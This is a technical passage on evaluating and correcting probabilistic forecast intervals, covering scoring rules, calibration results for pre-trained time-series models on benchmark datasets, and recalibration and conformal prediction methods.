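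The main alternative for scoring whole distributions is the logarithmic score, the negative log-likelihood used to train density models. It depends only on the density at the outcome, whereas the CRPS also gives credit for probability placed nearby. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds needed, one with a mean of 60 and a 95th percentile of 118, the other with a mean of 80 and a 95th percentile of 128. If 190 beds are needed, the logarithmic score favours the first because its upper tail is slightly heavier. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, is 88 for the second and 104 for the first because the second's quantiles are closer to 190, and a hospital that planned for the second would have been better prepared.

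Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast has severe consequences. But it can't be calculated from quantiles alone. If an outcome fell beyond the outermost quantile, the scorer would have to guess the shape of the tail.

### Comparing series of different sizes

These scores are in the units of the data, so the biggest sellers dominate an average over many products, just as they would dominate an unscaled training loss. The M4 forecasting competition therefore divided the interval score by the average absolute error of a naive forecast, which repeats an earlier value. If sales follow a random walk whose monthly changes have a standard deviation of 40, repeating last month's figure gives an average error of 32 units, so the 95% score of 236 becomes 7.4. A product with sales and errors 100 times as large would get the same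 scaled score. But a product whose sales have barely moved has a tiny divisor, so one surprising month can dominate the average.

Benchmarks for pre-trained models often use the weighted quantile loss instead. It doubles the sum of the pinball losses over a set of quantiles and periods, then divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes. A correct forecast for the running example has an average loss of about 4.9% of sales over the nine deciles. If the product were twice as volatile at the same sales level, this loss would double, but the M4 score would stay the same because the naive errors would double too.

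A score stays proper if the loss is divided by a figure fixed before the forecast, but not if each month's loss is divided by that month's sales. Low outcomes then count for more, so forecasters score best by shifting their quantiles down. In the earlier skewed example, the true 80% interval is 299 to 835, but reporting 255 to 711 gives the best expected score, even though it misses 5% of outcomes below and 19% above. The weighted quantile loss mostly avoids this problem because it divides by a total over many periods, which any single outcome barely affects.

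The scorer can also take logarithms of the limits and the outcome before scoring. The score stays proper because the quantiles keep their levels. On the log scale, the 80% interval scores 0.72 if sales are 580 and 0.87 if they are 420. Both outcomes are equally far outside the interval in units, but the miss at 420 is larger in relative terms. Zero has no logarithm, so the scorer has to add a constant first if sales can be zero.

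Epidemiologists disagree about whether to score forecasts on the log scale. Bracher and colleagues argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, whereas the log scale treats the two errors as equal. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* replies that absolute errors give little weight to predicting an upswing while numbers are still low. For a firm, the choice depends on whether its losses grow with the error in units or the percentage error. Stock costs usually grow with units, so it would make sense to convert the scores to money instead of taking logarithms.

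Whatever the scale, forecasters should be scored on the same months, since one who skips December will look better. Scores also vary by chance. Even for a correct forecaster, one month's 80% interval score has a standard deviation of about 106, so an average over 60 independent months has a standard error of about 14. Testing the monthly differences between two forecasters' scores removes some of this noise. Bracher and colleagues call the Diebold-Mariano test the most common, but say it has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for many related series.

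### Can a good score certify calibration?

A proper score rewards both calibration and sharpness, but critics object that it can hide poor calibration. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any model perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, another model has lower pinball loss on the same data but worse calibration. For example, a model that places all its quantiles exactly on each outcome has zero loss, but 100% of outcomes are at or below its 0.1 quantile, rather than 10%.

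No forecaster can do this with future outcomes, so the proof is less worrying than their experiment. As they trained a network on simulated data, its pinball loss on new data kept falling while its calibration on those data got worse. Its predicted distributions ended up narrower than the true noise. Chung and colleagues conclude that the pinball loss balances calibration and sharpness arbitrarily, and propose a training loss that lets the user set the balance. They also propose training on the interval score, but that is a weighted sum of pinball losses, so it changes the balance without letting the user set it directly.

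*Beyond Accuracy* makes a similar objection to the scores used in benchmarks. On blood glucose data, an ARIMA model had the lowest weighted quantile loss of seven models, 56.3 against 56.6 for the pre-trained model TiRex. But the share of outcomes at or below each decile forecast differed from the stated level by an average of 14 percentage points for ARIMA and 3 for TiRex. ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as TiRex's and covered far too many outcomes. The paper finds that the quantile loss and the M4 score often track the accuracy of the median forecast, which was similar for the two models. Accuracy may not explain every case, since on New York crime data the neural network N-BEATS had the lowest quantile loss despite a slightly higher scaled point error than several competitors.

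The running example shows why accuracy tends to dominate. Take the earlier forecaster who states a standard deviation of 30 when the true one is 40. The 80% intervals cover 66% of outcomes, but the average scores change much less:

| Score | Correct spread | Spread stated as 30 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 22.6 | 23.0 | 2% |
| 80% interval score | 140 | 149 | 6% |
| 95% interval score | 187 | 218 | 17% |

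A small gain in accuracy can outweigh such a fault in the CRPS. If the forecaster's true errors had a standard deviation of 39 instead of 40, and the stated standard deviation were still 30, the CRPS would be 22.3. That is better than the score of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 40, even though the first forecaster's 80% intervals cover only 68% of outcomes. The calibrated forecaster would still have the better 80% interval score, 140 against 144. A firm that cares about its outer limits should therefore score those limits directly, because an average over all quantiles mostly reflects the middle of the distribution.

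The usual reply, given in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), is to rank forecasters with proper scores and use separate measures of calibration and sharpness to find out what to improve. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen also warn that a score can hide the direction of a bias. The critics are right that a low score doesn't prove that 80% intervals cover 80% of outcomes. But ranking forecasters by calibration error would be worse because, as explained earlier, a forecaster can produce a flat histogram without using the available information.

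Even a sensible correction can force a trade-off between coverage and narrow intervals. In Gneiting and Raftery's air pressure data, multiplying the ensemble spread by 2.11 gave the 90% intervals 90% coverage, but multiplying it by 1.72 gave the best interval score, with intervals 18% narrower. The same multiplier was used for every forecast, and the ensemble's spread was far too small on some days. The smaller multiplier probably scored better because one large enough to fix coverage made the intervals too wide on the other days.

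In a US influenza forecasting contest in 2016–17, the model with better coverage had the worse weighted interval score. Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead forecasts from SARIMA, a seasonal ARIMA model, and KCDE, which estimates distributions from similar past situations. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and KCDE's covered 100%, so SARIMA's coverage was closer to the stated level. But SARIMA's score was worse, at 0.35 percentage points against 0.25 for KCDE. The two models' intervals were similar in width, and KCDE's were better placed.

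The same can happen when the more accurate forecaster is overconfident. Return to the two sales forecasters of whom only one knows a competitor's discount in advance. The informed forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 40, but suppose this forecaster now states 35. The other has errors with a standard deviation of 50 and states it correctly:

| Forecaster | Width of 80% interval | Coverage | Average interval score |
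|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, slightly overconfident | 90 | 74% | 142 |
| Uninformed, calibrated | 128 | 80% | 175 |

The informed forecaster would keep the better score until the intervals narrowed to about 52 units and covered only 49% of outcomes. Widening them to 103 units would restore 80% coverage and lower the score to 140. The uninformed forecaster can't improve the score by changing the width.

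## How well models' intervals have covered

In the largest tests of forecast intervals before pre-trained models, organisers of contests and forecasting hubs collected 95% intervals from many teams. The largest recent tests, which evaluate pre-trained models, mostly use deciles, so their widest interval is usually 80%.

### The M4 competition and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The organisers of the 2018 M4 competition asked entrants to forecast 100,000 series, mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly, and invited them to add 95% intervals. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report the results in *The M4 Competition*. The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and his intervals contained about 95% of outcomes. The runners-up used a weighted combination of standard methods, and their intervals contained about 96%. The organisers said these were the first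 methods they knew of that did not considerably underestimate uncertainty.

The simplest benchmark repeated the latest value and used random-walk intervals. These intervals contained about 86% of outcomes overall, about 72% for yearly series and 93% for monthly series. Coverage was probably lower for yearly series because many of them grow steadily, so a forecast of no change is biased as well as uncertain.

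Standard methods do better on long monthly histories. In 2026, Ebrahim and colleagues ran current versions of them on 1,000 of the M4 monthly series, most with more than 20 years of data. The 80% intervals from automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing and a seasonal naive forecast each contained about 78% of outcomes. Those from Theta, a method that did well in an earlier contest, contained 72%.

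M4 entrants submitted their intervals without having the outcomes, and the overall coverage figure has almost no sampling error because it averages over 100,000 series. But a firm can't learn from that average whether the intervals for its own product were too wide or too narrow.

Each week from April 2020, teams submitted real-time forecasts of deaths to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them into an ensemble by taking the mean, and later the median, of the submitted quantiles at each level. Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated the ensemble and 27 individual models in *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States*. For most individual models, the 95% intervals contained fewer than 95% of outcomes. The ensemble's coverage was closer to 95% than that of most models, and its forecasts were the most consistently accurate.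 Across models, errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

Nobody could have trained a model on these outcomes, because they had not happened yet. But a new wave could push deaths above the upper limits of many models' intervals in many states during the same weeks. The Hub's thousands of intervals therefore provide much less evidence than thousands of independent ones would.

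### Five pre-trained models on six datasets

*Beyond Accuracy* tested the pre-trained models Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong against ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS. The models made about 450,000 forecasts, each 64 steps long. The table gives the pooled calibration error, the average distance in percentage points between a decile's stated level and the share of outcomes at or below it:

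| Dataset | Five pre-trained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2 to 1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales, daily | 3.1 to 5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 3.1 to 5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8 to 7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| New York crime, daily | 1.4 to 3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| US patents, monthly | 15.4 to 25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |

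The pre-trained models had an error of 5 points or less in 20 of 25 cases, excluding patents. The paper treats 5 points as a rough threshold for good calibration, which is generous. If forecasts are normal and centred correctly, and only their width is wrong, an error of 5 points means that the 80% intervals contain only 65% of outcomes when they are too narrow, or about 92% when they are too wide.

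A second measure, average coverage over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals, shows whether a model's intervals are too narrow or too wide. The correct average is 50%. Outside the patent data, the pre-trained models' averages ranged from 40% to 56%, with no general tendency in either direction. ARIMA's ranged from 76% to 91%, so its intervals were far too wide.

ARIMA's result is probably weak evidence about ARIMA in general. The paper also tested the models on pure random noise, where ARIMA should be almost perfect. Its intervals were twice as wide as they should have been, both there and on a simple autoregression. Being off by nearly the same factor on data that suit the method suggests a fault in how this test produced the quantiles. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, automatic ARIMA's 80% intervals contained 79% of outcomes on average. The pre-trained models' own results don't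 depend on the ARIMA baseline, and their intervals on the noise had almost exactly the right width.

All models did badly on patents, but narrow intervals were not always the main reason. Chronos-Bolt's average coverage was 47%, close to the correct 50%, yet its deciles were off by 17.6 points on average. The most likely explanation is that its quantiles were often too high or too low together. If so, wider intervals would hide the problem without correcting it.

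#### Normal distributions and heavy tails

As mentioned earlier, *Beyond Accuracy* also attached different outputs to the same networks, and the normal distribution had the worst calibration. Its intervals were consistently too wide. The paper suggests that the normal shape is too limited, and a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose sales errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a model fits a normal distribution with the correct standard deviation. Rare large errors raise the standard deviation, so the normal curve is too wide in the middle:

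| Normal interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 96% |

A test based on deciles would show that this forecast is clearly underconfident, although its 95% interval is nearly right. A model's results for 80% intervals therefore may not hold for its 95% intervals.

#### Long forecasts

Calibration generally got worse as the models forecast further ahead, but at 64 steps the pre-trained models' calibration errors were still close to or below 5 points for reviews, shop sales and crime.

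The problem was larger when models had to feed their own forecasts back to reach 256 steps, and all the models that did this gave intervals that were too narrow. Branching by quantile with passes of 16 or 32 steps was the worst, with average coverage often below 35% when it should have been 50%. This agrees with the earlier random-walk example, in which branching lost part of the uncertainty at every pass. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast 256 steps without feeding anything back, had no marked bias toward intervals that were too narrow or too wide.

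### Fourteen models on 55 datasets

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* is a later study that covers more models and many more kinds of data. It tests 14 pre-trained models on 55 dataset configurations from the benchmark GIFT-Eval, where a configuration is a dataset at one sampling frequency. It reports the three calibration errors defined earlier: pooled, separate for each horizon, and separate for each horizon and predicted value. Seven of the models had these average errors, in percentage points:

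| Model | Pooled | By horizon | By horizon and predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Across all 14 models, the error measured separately at each horizon was about 40% higher than the pooled error. Of the gaps that could be tested, 82% were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

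Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. If its errors were normal and centred correctly, its intervals were about 41% as wide as they should have been. For the firm with sales of 500 units, that would mean a range of 479 to 521 instead of 449 to 551. Sundial builds its intervals from sampled paths, and raising the number of paths from 100 to 500 barely changed its errors, so the poor coverage was not caused by too few samples.

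#### Errors that cancel

Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle are the clearest case of cancellation. Their pooled error was 0.8 points, but their error by horizon was 9.8 points. Coverage rose and fell with the time of day and was off by as much as 38 points at some hours. Over the 48 hours of each forecast, the hours with too much coverage offset those with too little, so the pooled error understates the error for a driver planning for one particular hour.

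Errors in high and low forecasts can also cancel out. Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly air pollution had an error by horizon of only 3.2 points. But 26% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile when that quantile was in the highest fifth of its predictions, and only 2% did when it was in the lowest fifth, instead of 10% in both cases. The forecasts of high pollution were too high, so warnings of bad days were less reliable than one would expect from the overall error.

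The paper found the same pattern in other models and datasets. It was mild for TiRex on weekly electricity use, where the shares were 12% and 6%. For a firm, such a fault would mean the lower limit fails most often just after the model forecasts an unusually good month.

Some of the apparent error comes from repeated values in the data. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so a perfect forecast sets every quantile to zero. All outcomes are then at or below the 0.1 quantile, rather than the expected 10%, and it appears to be wrong by 90 points. This effect doesn't explain the main results, because leaving out datasets with many identical values only reduced the average gap between the second and third measures from 3.5 to 3.3 points.

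#### Why the two studies can both be right

*Beyond Accuracy* concludes that pre-trained models are well calibrated, while the later *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* finds widespread miscalibration. But their pooled errors are close for the two models that both papers tested in the same version. *Beyond Accuracy* gives an average of 5.6 points for TiRex and 5.8 for Chronos-Bolt over its six datasets, including patents. The later paper gives 5.0 and 5.1 over its 55 configurations.

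Most of the disagreement comes from how each study measures error. *Beyond Accuracy* pools all horizons, and counting each horizon separately raises the error for both models to 8.0 points. The choice of models also contributes, since Sundial and Chronos-T5, the worst in the later study, were not in the earlier one.

The studies agree that long forecasts are less reliable. In the later study, the average error by horizon on the 21 configurations with three forecast lengths rose from 7.3 points for forecasts of about 49 steps to 14.4 points for about 737 steps. The error at the worst step rose from 13 to 30 points.

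For a firm that wants to know what share of all its intervals will contain the actual value over a year, the pooled error is the relevant measure. The error by horizon is larger, and it is more relevant if the firm has to make a separate decision each month.

### TimesFM-3 on series with a known origin

Real data make it hard to find out why an interval failed, because nobody knows the true distribution. Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by generating 7,200 series of their own, 200 for each combination of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations). TimesFM-3 and five classical methods then forecast the next 12 steps of each series.

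Averaged over the nine processes, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained between 80% and 83% of outcomes at every series length. Before making any forecasts, Ebrahim and colleagues had predicted that these intervals would be too narrow and would get worse over the 12 steps, but neither happened. The classical methods' intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes with 24 observations, and at least 80% from 96 observations onwards.

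The average again hides large differences. Across the 36 combinations of process and length, TimesFM-3's coverage ranged from 58% to 92%. Its typical distance from 80% was 4.7 points, compared with 6.6 for automatic ARIMA, 10.1 for automatic exponential smoothing and 14.4 for the seasonal naive forecast. These are the averages over the four lengths for six of the processes:

| Process | TimesFM-3 | Automatic ARIMA | Automatic exponential smoothing |
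|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, φ = 0.7 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Upward drift with lasting shocks | 70% | 71% | 62% |
| Trend and season, from an exponential smoothing model | 82% | 72% | 69% |
| Sudden change of level | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| Growth that levels off | 85% | 83% | 77% |
| Intermittent demand | 82% | 84% | 84% |

The second and third rows show that intervals can contain too few outcomes even when the model is of the right type. ARIMA is the correct family for the drifting series, but its intervals contained only 71% of outcomes. The seasonal series came from an exponential smoothing model, but exponential smoothing's intervals did worst on them. The 24 months of data covered only two seasonal cycles, and the software never chose a seasonal model for this process.

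#### After a change of level

In the series with a sudden change, the level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. Every classical method's 80% intervals then contained at least 97% of outcomes.

The classical intervals achieved this by being very wide. With 24 observations, the jump raises the estimated standard deviation of the monthly changes by about 75%. It may also lead the software to treat ordinary shocks as permanent, which widens the intervals further at longer horizons. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide, contained 83% to 89% of outcomes, and had the best interval score at every length.

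No series in the simulation jumped again during the forecast, so the extra width was unnecessary. A real firm can't be sure its sales won't jump again. If they jumped because it won a large customer, it could lose that customer next month, and the wide interval would reflect that risk better than the narrow one.

#### A correct 80% interval can cover 94%

The coverage figures for intermittent demand are probably too low, even though they look good. In this process, each month has a 30% chance of sales, and the number sold in a month with sales is one plus a random count that averages four. The 0.1 quantile is 0 and the 0.9 quantile is 6, so the correct central 80% interval runs from 0 to 6. Because sales come in whole units, that interval contains about 94% of outcomes.

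TimesFM-3's 82% therefore seems to match the stated level but is 12 points below what the correct interval would achieve. Its crossed or fractional quantiles may be part of the reason. For example, if the true upper quantile is 6, a forecast of 5.9 is only 0.1 too low but excludes every month with six sales. For slow-selling items, a firm should compare coverage with what a correct whole-number interval would give, or score the quantiles directly.

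#### How far the simulation carries over

Ebrahim and colleagues used simulated data, so they could be certain that TimesFM-3 had never been trained on the same series. It may have been trained on similar ones, since its training data include artificial series whose details are not public. The researchers could not measure how much this helped the model.

The simulated series are also cleaner than real ones. Ebrahim and colleagues compared them with M4 monthly series on features such as the strength of trend and seasonality. Only about half of the M4 series had a close match among the simulated ones. Varying each process's settings raised the share to 76%, but the coverage figures above come from the fixed settings.

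Twelve steps is also short for some uses. In a later check with 48 steps, coverage fell from 79% over the first 12 steps to 76% over the last 24 for TimesFM-3, and from 76% to 72% for ARIMA.

### Data the models may have seen before

A pre-trained model can do well in a test because the test series were in its training data. Meyer and colleagues (2025), whom Ebrahim and colleagues cite, examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data.

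Earlier exposure to the test data is a possible problem in both studies that used real data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had trained on the shop sales data. This doesn't seem to have helped their calibration, since their errors of 4.5 and 5.2 points were the two largest among the five pre-trained models on that dataset. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* describes its models as "zero-shot", meaning that nobody retrained them on the test datasets, but they could still have seen the data in their original training. The original Chronos models, for example, had trained on M4 monthly series, excluding the last 18 months of each.

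The most direct remedy is to test on data newer than the model. Ebrahim and colleagues did this by forecasting 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026 with ARIMA and TimesFM-3, whose documented training data end in 2023. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 84% of outcomes, compared with 76% on the M4 series. ARIMA's 80% intervals contained 91%, compared with 78% on M4.

Coverage was probably high because the 20 years of history included the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, while the test period had no comparable shock. All 101 series come from the same 18 months in the same economy, so, like the COVID-19 forecasts, they are far from 101 independent tests. A recession in 2025 could have made coverage much lower for every method.

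### Evidence on 95% intervals

None of these three studies tested a 95% interval from a pre-trained model, because their main tests used only deciles. The closest evidence is a further test in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, which measured outer quantiles for four models on 42 configurations. The table gives the average error by horizon, in percentage points:

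| Quantile | Moirai-Base | Chronos-2 | Chronos-T5-Small | Sundial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| 0.05 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| 0.10 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| 0.90 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 12.8 |

Chronos-T5-Small and Sundial would be unsafe for anyone who relies on their outer quantiles. The 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles form a 98% interval, which should miss 2% of outcomes. The errors in the table imply that Chronos-T5-Small's 98% intervals missed about a fifth of outcomes and Sundial's missed more than a quarter.

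The paper notes that the two better models' errors shrink towards the tails, but the stated probabilities shrink too. Moirai-Base's error is about half of the stated 10% at the 0.10 quantile, and as large as the stated 1% at the 0.01 quantile. An event with a forecast probability of 1% could therefore easily happen 2% of the time, or almost never.

The ends of a 95% interval are the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles, which lie between the levels in the table. Interpolating suggests an error of nearly 2 percentage points at each end for Moirai-Base and Chronos-2. A 95% interval would contain about 91% of outcomes at that horizon if outcomes fell outside it too often at both ends, and about 99% if they did so too rarely at both. These are rough estimates from averages, and coverage on a firm's own series could be much better or worse.

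## Correcting intervals that cover too little or too much

When past intervals have covered too little or too much, a forecaster can often correct the next ones without changing the model. Every correction method uses past outcomes, and most assume that future errors will resemble past ones.

### Relabelling the quantiles

Suppose 18 of the last 100 monthly outcomes fell below a model's 0.1 quantile, which is more than chance would explain. One remedy is to replace that quantile with a lower one from the same model. For example, if sales errors have a standard deviation of 40 units but the model's estimate is about 29, its 0.1 quantile is 463, and about 18% of outcomes fall below that. The correct 0.1 quantile is 449, which is roughly the model's 0.04 quantile, so the forecaster issues the model's 0.04 quantile as the 0.1 quantile.

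A full correction does the same at every level, using a function g that never decreases:

$$\hat Q_{\text{new}}(\tau)=\hat Q\big(g(\tau)\big).$$

Here g(0.1) is about 0.04. Isotonic recalibration estimates g by plotting the observed share of outcomes against each stated level and joining the points with a curve that never falls. Reading the curve backwards, from observed share to stated level, gives g.

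A model that outputs only deciles has no 0.04 quantile, but the forecaster can keep 463 and relabel it as the 0.18 quantile. If 18% of outcomes also exceed the 0.9 quantile, though, the model's widest interval covers only 64% of outcomes, so relabelling can't produce an 80% interval.

In November 2026, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reported tests of relabelling on 14 pre-trained models and 42 dataset configurations. Each map was fitted on the earliest 20% of the forecasts and tested on the later ones. Isotonic recalibration cut the pooled error by 37%, the horizon-wise error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. The worst models improved most. Pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Sundial, Chronos-T5 and TimesFM-2.5, and by 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models.

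Relabelling can also do harm. It reduced the horizon-wise error in only 62% of model and dataset combinations. When the fitting forecasts were drawn at random from the whole period, relabelling cut the pooled error by 67% instead of 37%. A firm can't fit a correction on future data, so 37% is the relevant figure. The gap suggests that the models' faults change over time.

The paper's clearest success is with Chronos-2 on a dataset of many series of daily traffic speeds in Seattle. The model's 90% intervals covered 77% of later outcomes before the correction and 91% after it. The corrected intervals run from the model's 0.021 quantile to its 0.975 quantile instead of from 0.05 to 0.95, which was possible because the researchers had run Chronos-2 with quantile levels from 0.01 to 0.99.

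### One map for several horizons

These tests used a single map for all horizons, which can't remove errors that differ between horizons. In an earlier example, 95% of outcomes were at or below the 0.9 quantile one month ahead and 85% two months ahead. The pooled share was 90%, so a map fitted to the pooled record would leave the 0.9 quantile unchanged at both horizons.

No other single map can fix both months either. If it picks a higher quantile, the share one month ahead stays at 95% or rises, so that month is still off by at least 5 points. If it picks a lower one, the share two months ahead stays at 85% or falls. Either way, the average error over the two months is at least 2.5 points. The paper proves the general rule:

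$$\text{horizon-wise error after relabelling}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(\text{horizon-wise error}-\text{pooled error}),$$

where both errors on the right are those of the original forecasts.

This happened with Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds, whose errors cancelled out over the day. Relabelling raised their horizon-wise error on the later data from 10.5 to 11.7 points. Using a separate map for each horizon avoids the problem, but each map is fitted to less data.

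Errors that depend on the predicted value also remain, because the map applies the same correction to high and low forecasts. For the same model's air pollution forecasts, the gap between the quantile-conditioned and horizon-wise errors fell only from 4.1 to 3.8 points.

### Split conformal prediction

Relabelling comes with no guarantee for the next outcome. Conformal prediction provides one, under a condition that time series often break. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs only point forecasts. For an 80% interval with 99 held-out months, it works as follows:

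1. Fit the forecasting model on the early data and leave it unchanged afterwards.
2. Forecast each of the 99 later months and record the absolute error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 80th smallest, say 52 units.
4. Issue the next point forecast plus or minus that number. For a forecast of 500, the interval is 448 to 552.

With n held-out errors and a nominal level of 1−α, the rule is to take the kth smallest, where

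$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{the next outcome falls inside the interval})\ge 1-\alpha,$$

provided that the held-out errors and the next error are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. The errors don't have to be normal, and the forecasting model doesn't have to be correct.

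The proof depends only on the rank of the next error when it is pooled with the 99 held-out errors. If all orders are equally probable and there are no ties, this rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The next error is no larger than the 80th smallest held-out error exactly when its rank is 80 or lower, which has a probability of 80/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

The 80% coverage is an average over both the possible sets of held-out errors and the months being forecast. A firm has only one set, and its 80th smallest error may be unusually small or large. If the errors are independent, an interval based on 99 of them has a true coverage between about 72% and 87% for 95% of possible sets.

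Using absolute errors also reduces the number of held-out errors needed for a 95% interval to 19, from 39 with the earlier method, which took a percentile of past errors at each end. With fewer than 19, k exceeds n and the interval is infinitely wide. The method needs fewer errors because it treats the two sides alike, so if the forecasts are biased, most misses may fall on one side. Wang and Girolimetto describe calibrating each tail separately at α/2 instead, which guarantees coverage of at least 1−α for the whole interval.

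### Adjusting forecast quantiles

Split conformal intervals have the same width every month, which is wasteful if some months are easier to forecast than others. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from forecast quantiles instead of a point forecast. For each held-out month with lower quantile l, upper quantile u and outcome y, they calculate

$$E=\max(l-y,\;y-u).$$

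If the outcome missed the interval, E is the size of the miss. If it fell inside, E is negative and measures the distance to the nearer end. The forecaster takes the kth smallest E, using the same k as before, and calls it c. The new interval is

$$[\,l-c,\;u+c\,].$$

In the earlier quantile regression example, the 80% interval was 449 to 551 after a month with 500 sales and 509 to 631 after one with 600. If c is 6, the corrected intervals are 443 to 557 and 503 to 637, so the second is still wider. If the original intervals covered too much, c is negative and the correction narrows them.

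The guarantee and the proof are the same as before, with E in place of the absolute error. A lemma in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* also shows that, if there are no ties, coverage exceeds the stated level by at most 1/n, or about one percentage point with 99 held-out months.

Adjusting every interval by the same amount c can't fix intervals that are too narrow in December and too wide in June. The quantile forecasts have to capture the difference between months.

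*The Forecast After the Forecast* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for forecasters who have only a point forecast from a model they can't change. They train a small extra network to predict the size of each error, divide the held-out errors by their predicted sizes, and apply the conformal rule to the ratios. If the predicted size is 30 units for most months and 60 for December, and the rule gives a ratio of 1.6, the interval extends 48 units on either side of the forecast in most months and 96 in December.

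### Why time series break the guarantee

The errors of a sales forecast rarely satisfy exchangeability, because their order matters. If their standard deviation has recently risen from 40 to 60 units, an interval of 51 units on either side covers only about 61% of outcomes until enough new errors have entered the record. Errors can also depend on one another. When volatile months come in runs, a large error one month makes a large error the next month more likely, so the next error is no longer equally likely to have any rank. Wang and Girolimetto note that refitting the model at each origin can also break exchangeability.

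Even so, split conformal prediction often works well on time series. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) calls this surprising and tries to explain it. One intuitive reason is that dependence often fades within a few months, so most of the 99 held-out errors have almost no connection with the next forecast's error, and average coverage stays close to the stated level. Fading dependence doesn't help if the size of the errors has changed permanently, and it doesn't protect coverage during a volatile spell.

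One way to handle change over time is to give recent errors more weight. Wang and Girolimetto describe a version that reserves some weight for an infinitely large error, as the rank argument requires. If the errors are not exchangeable, coverage can fall by at most an amount that depends on how much the weighted errors differ from the next one.

Giving older errors less weight shrinks the effective size of the record. Suppose the newest error has a weight of 1, each older one counts 10% less than the one after it, and the infinite error also has a weight of 1. The real errors' weights then add up to less than 10, so the infinite error has more than 1/11 of the total weight, or about 9%. An 80% interval can still be finite, but a 95% interval is infinitely wide however long the record is.

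### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and steer by results. Their method keeps a working miss rate, $\alpha_t$, and builds each interval from past errors at the level $1-\alpha_t$. After each outcome, it updates the rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-m_t),$$

where α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With a target of 0.2 and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.004, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. One miss for every four hits leaves it unchanged.

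This adjustment is slow. Ten misses in a row lower the working rate from 0.2 to 0.16. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 40, this widens the interval from 51 to 56 units on either side.

The method's guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes. After T periods,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

Adding up all the updates shows why. The average miss rate minus the target equals $(\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1})/(T\gamma)$, so this difference is small unless the working rate has moved a long way. But the working rate can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When it is below 0, the interval is infinitely wide, so the next outcome is a hit and the rate rises. When it is above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the rate falls.

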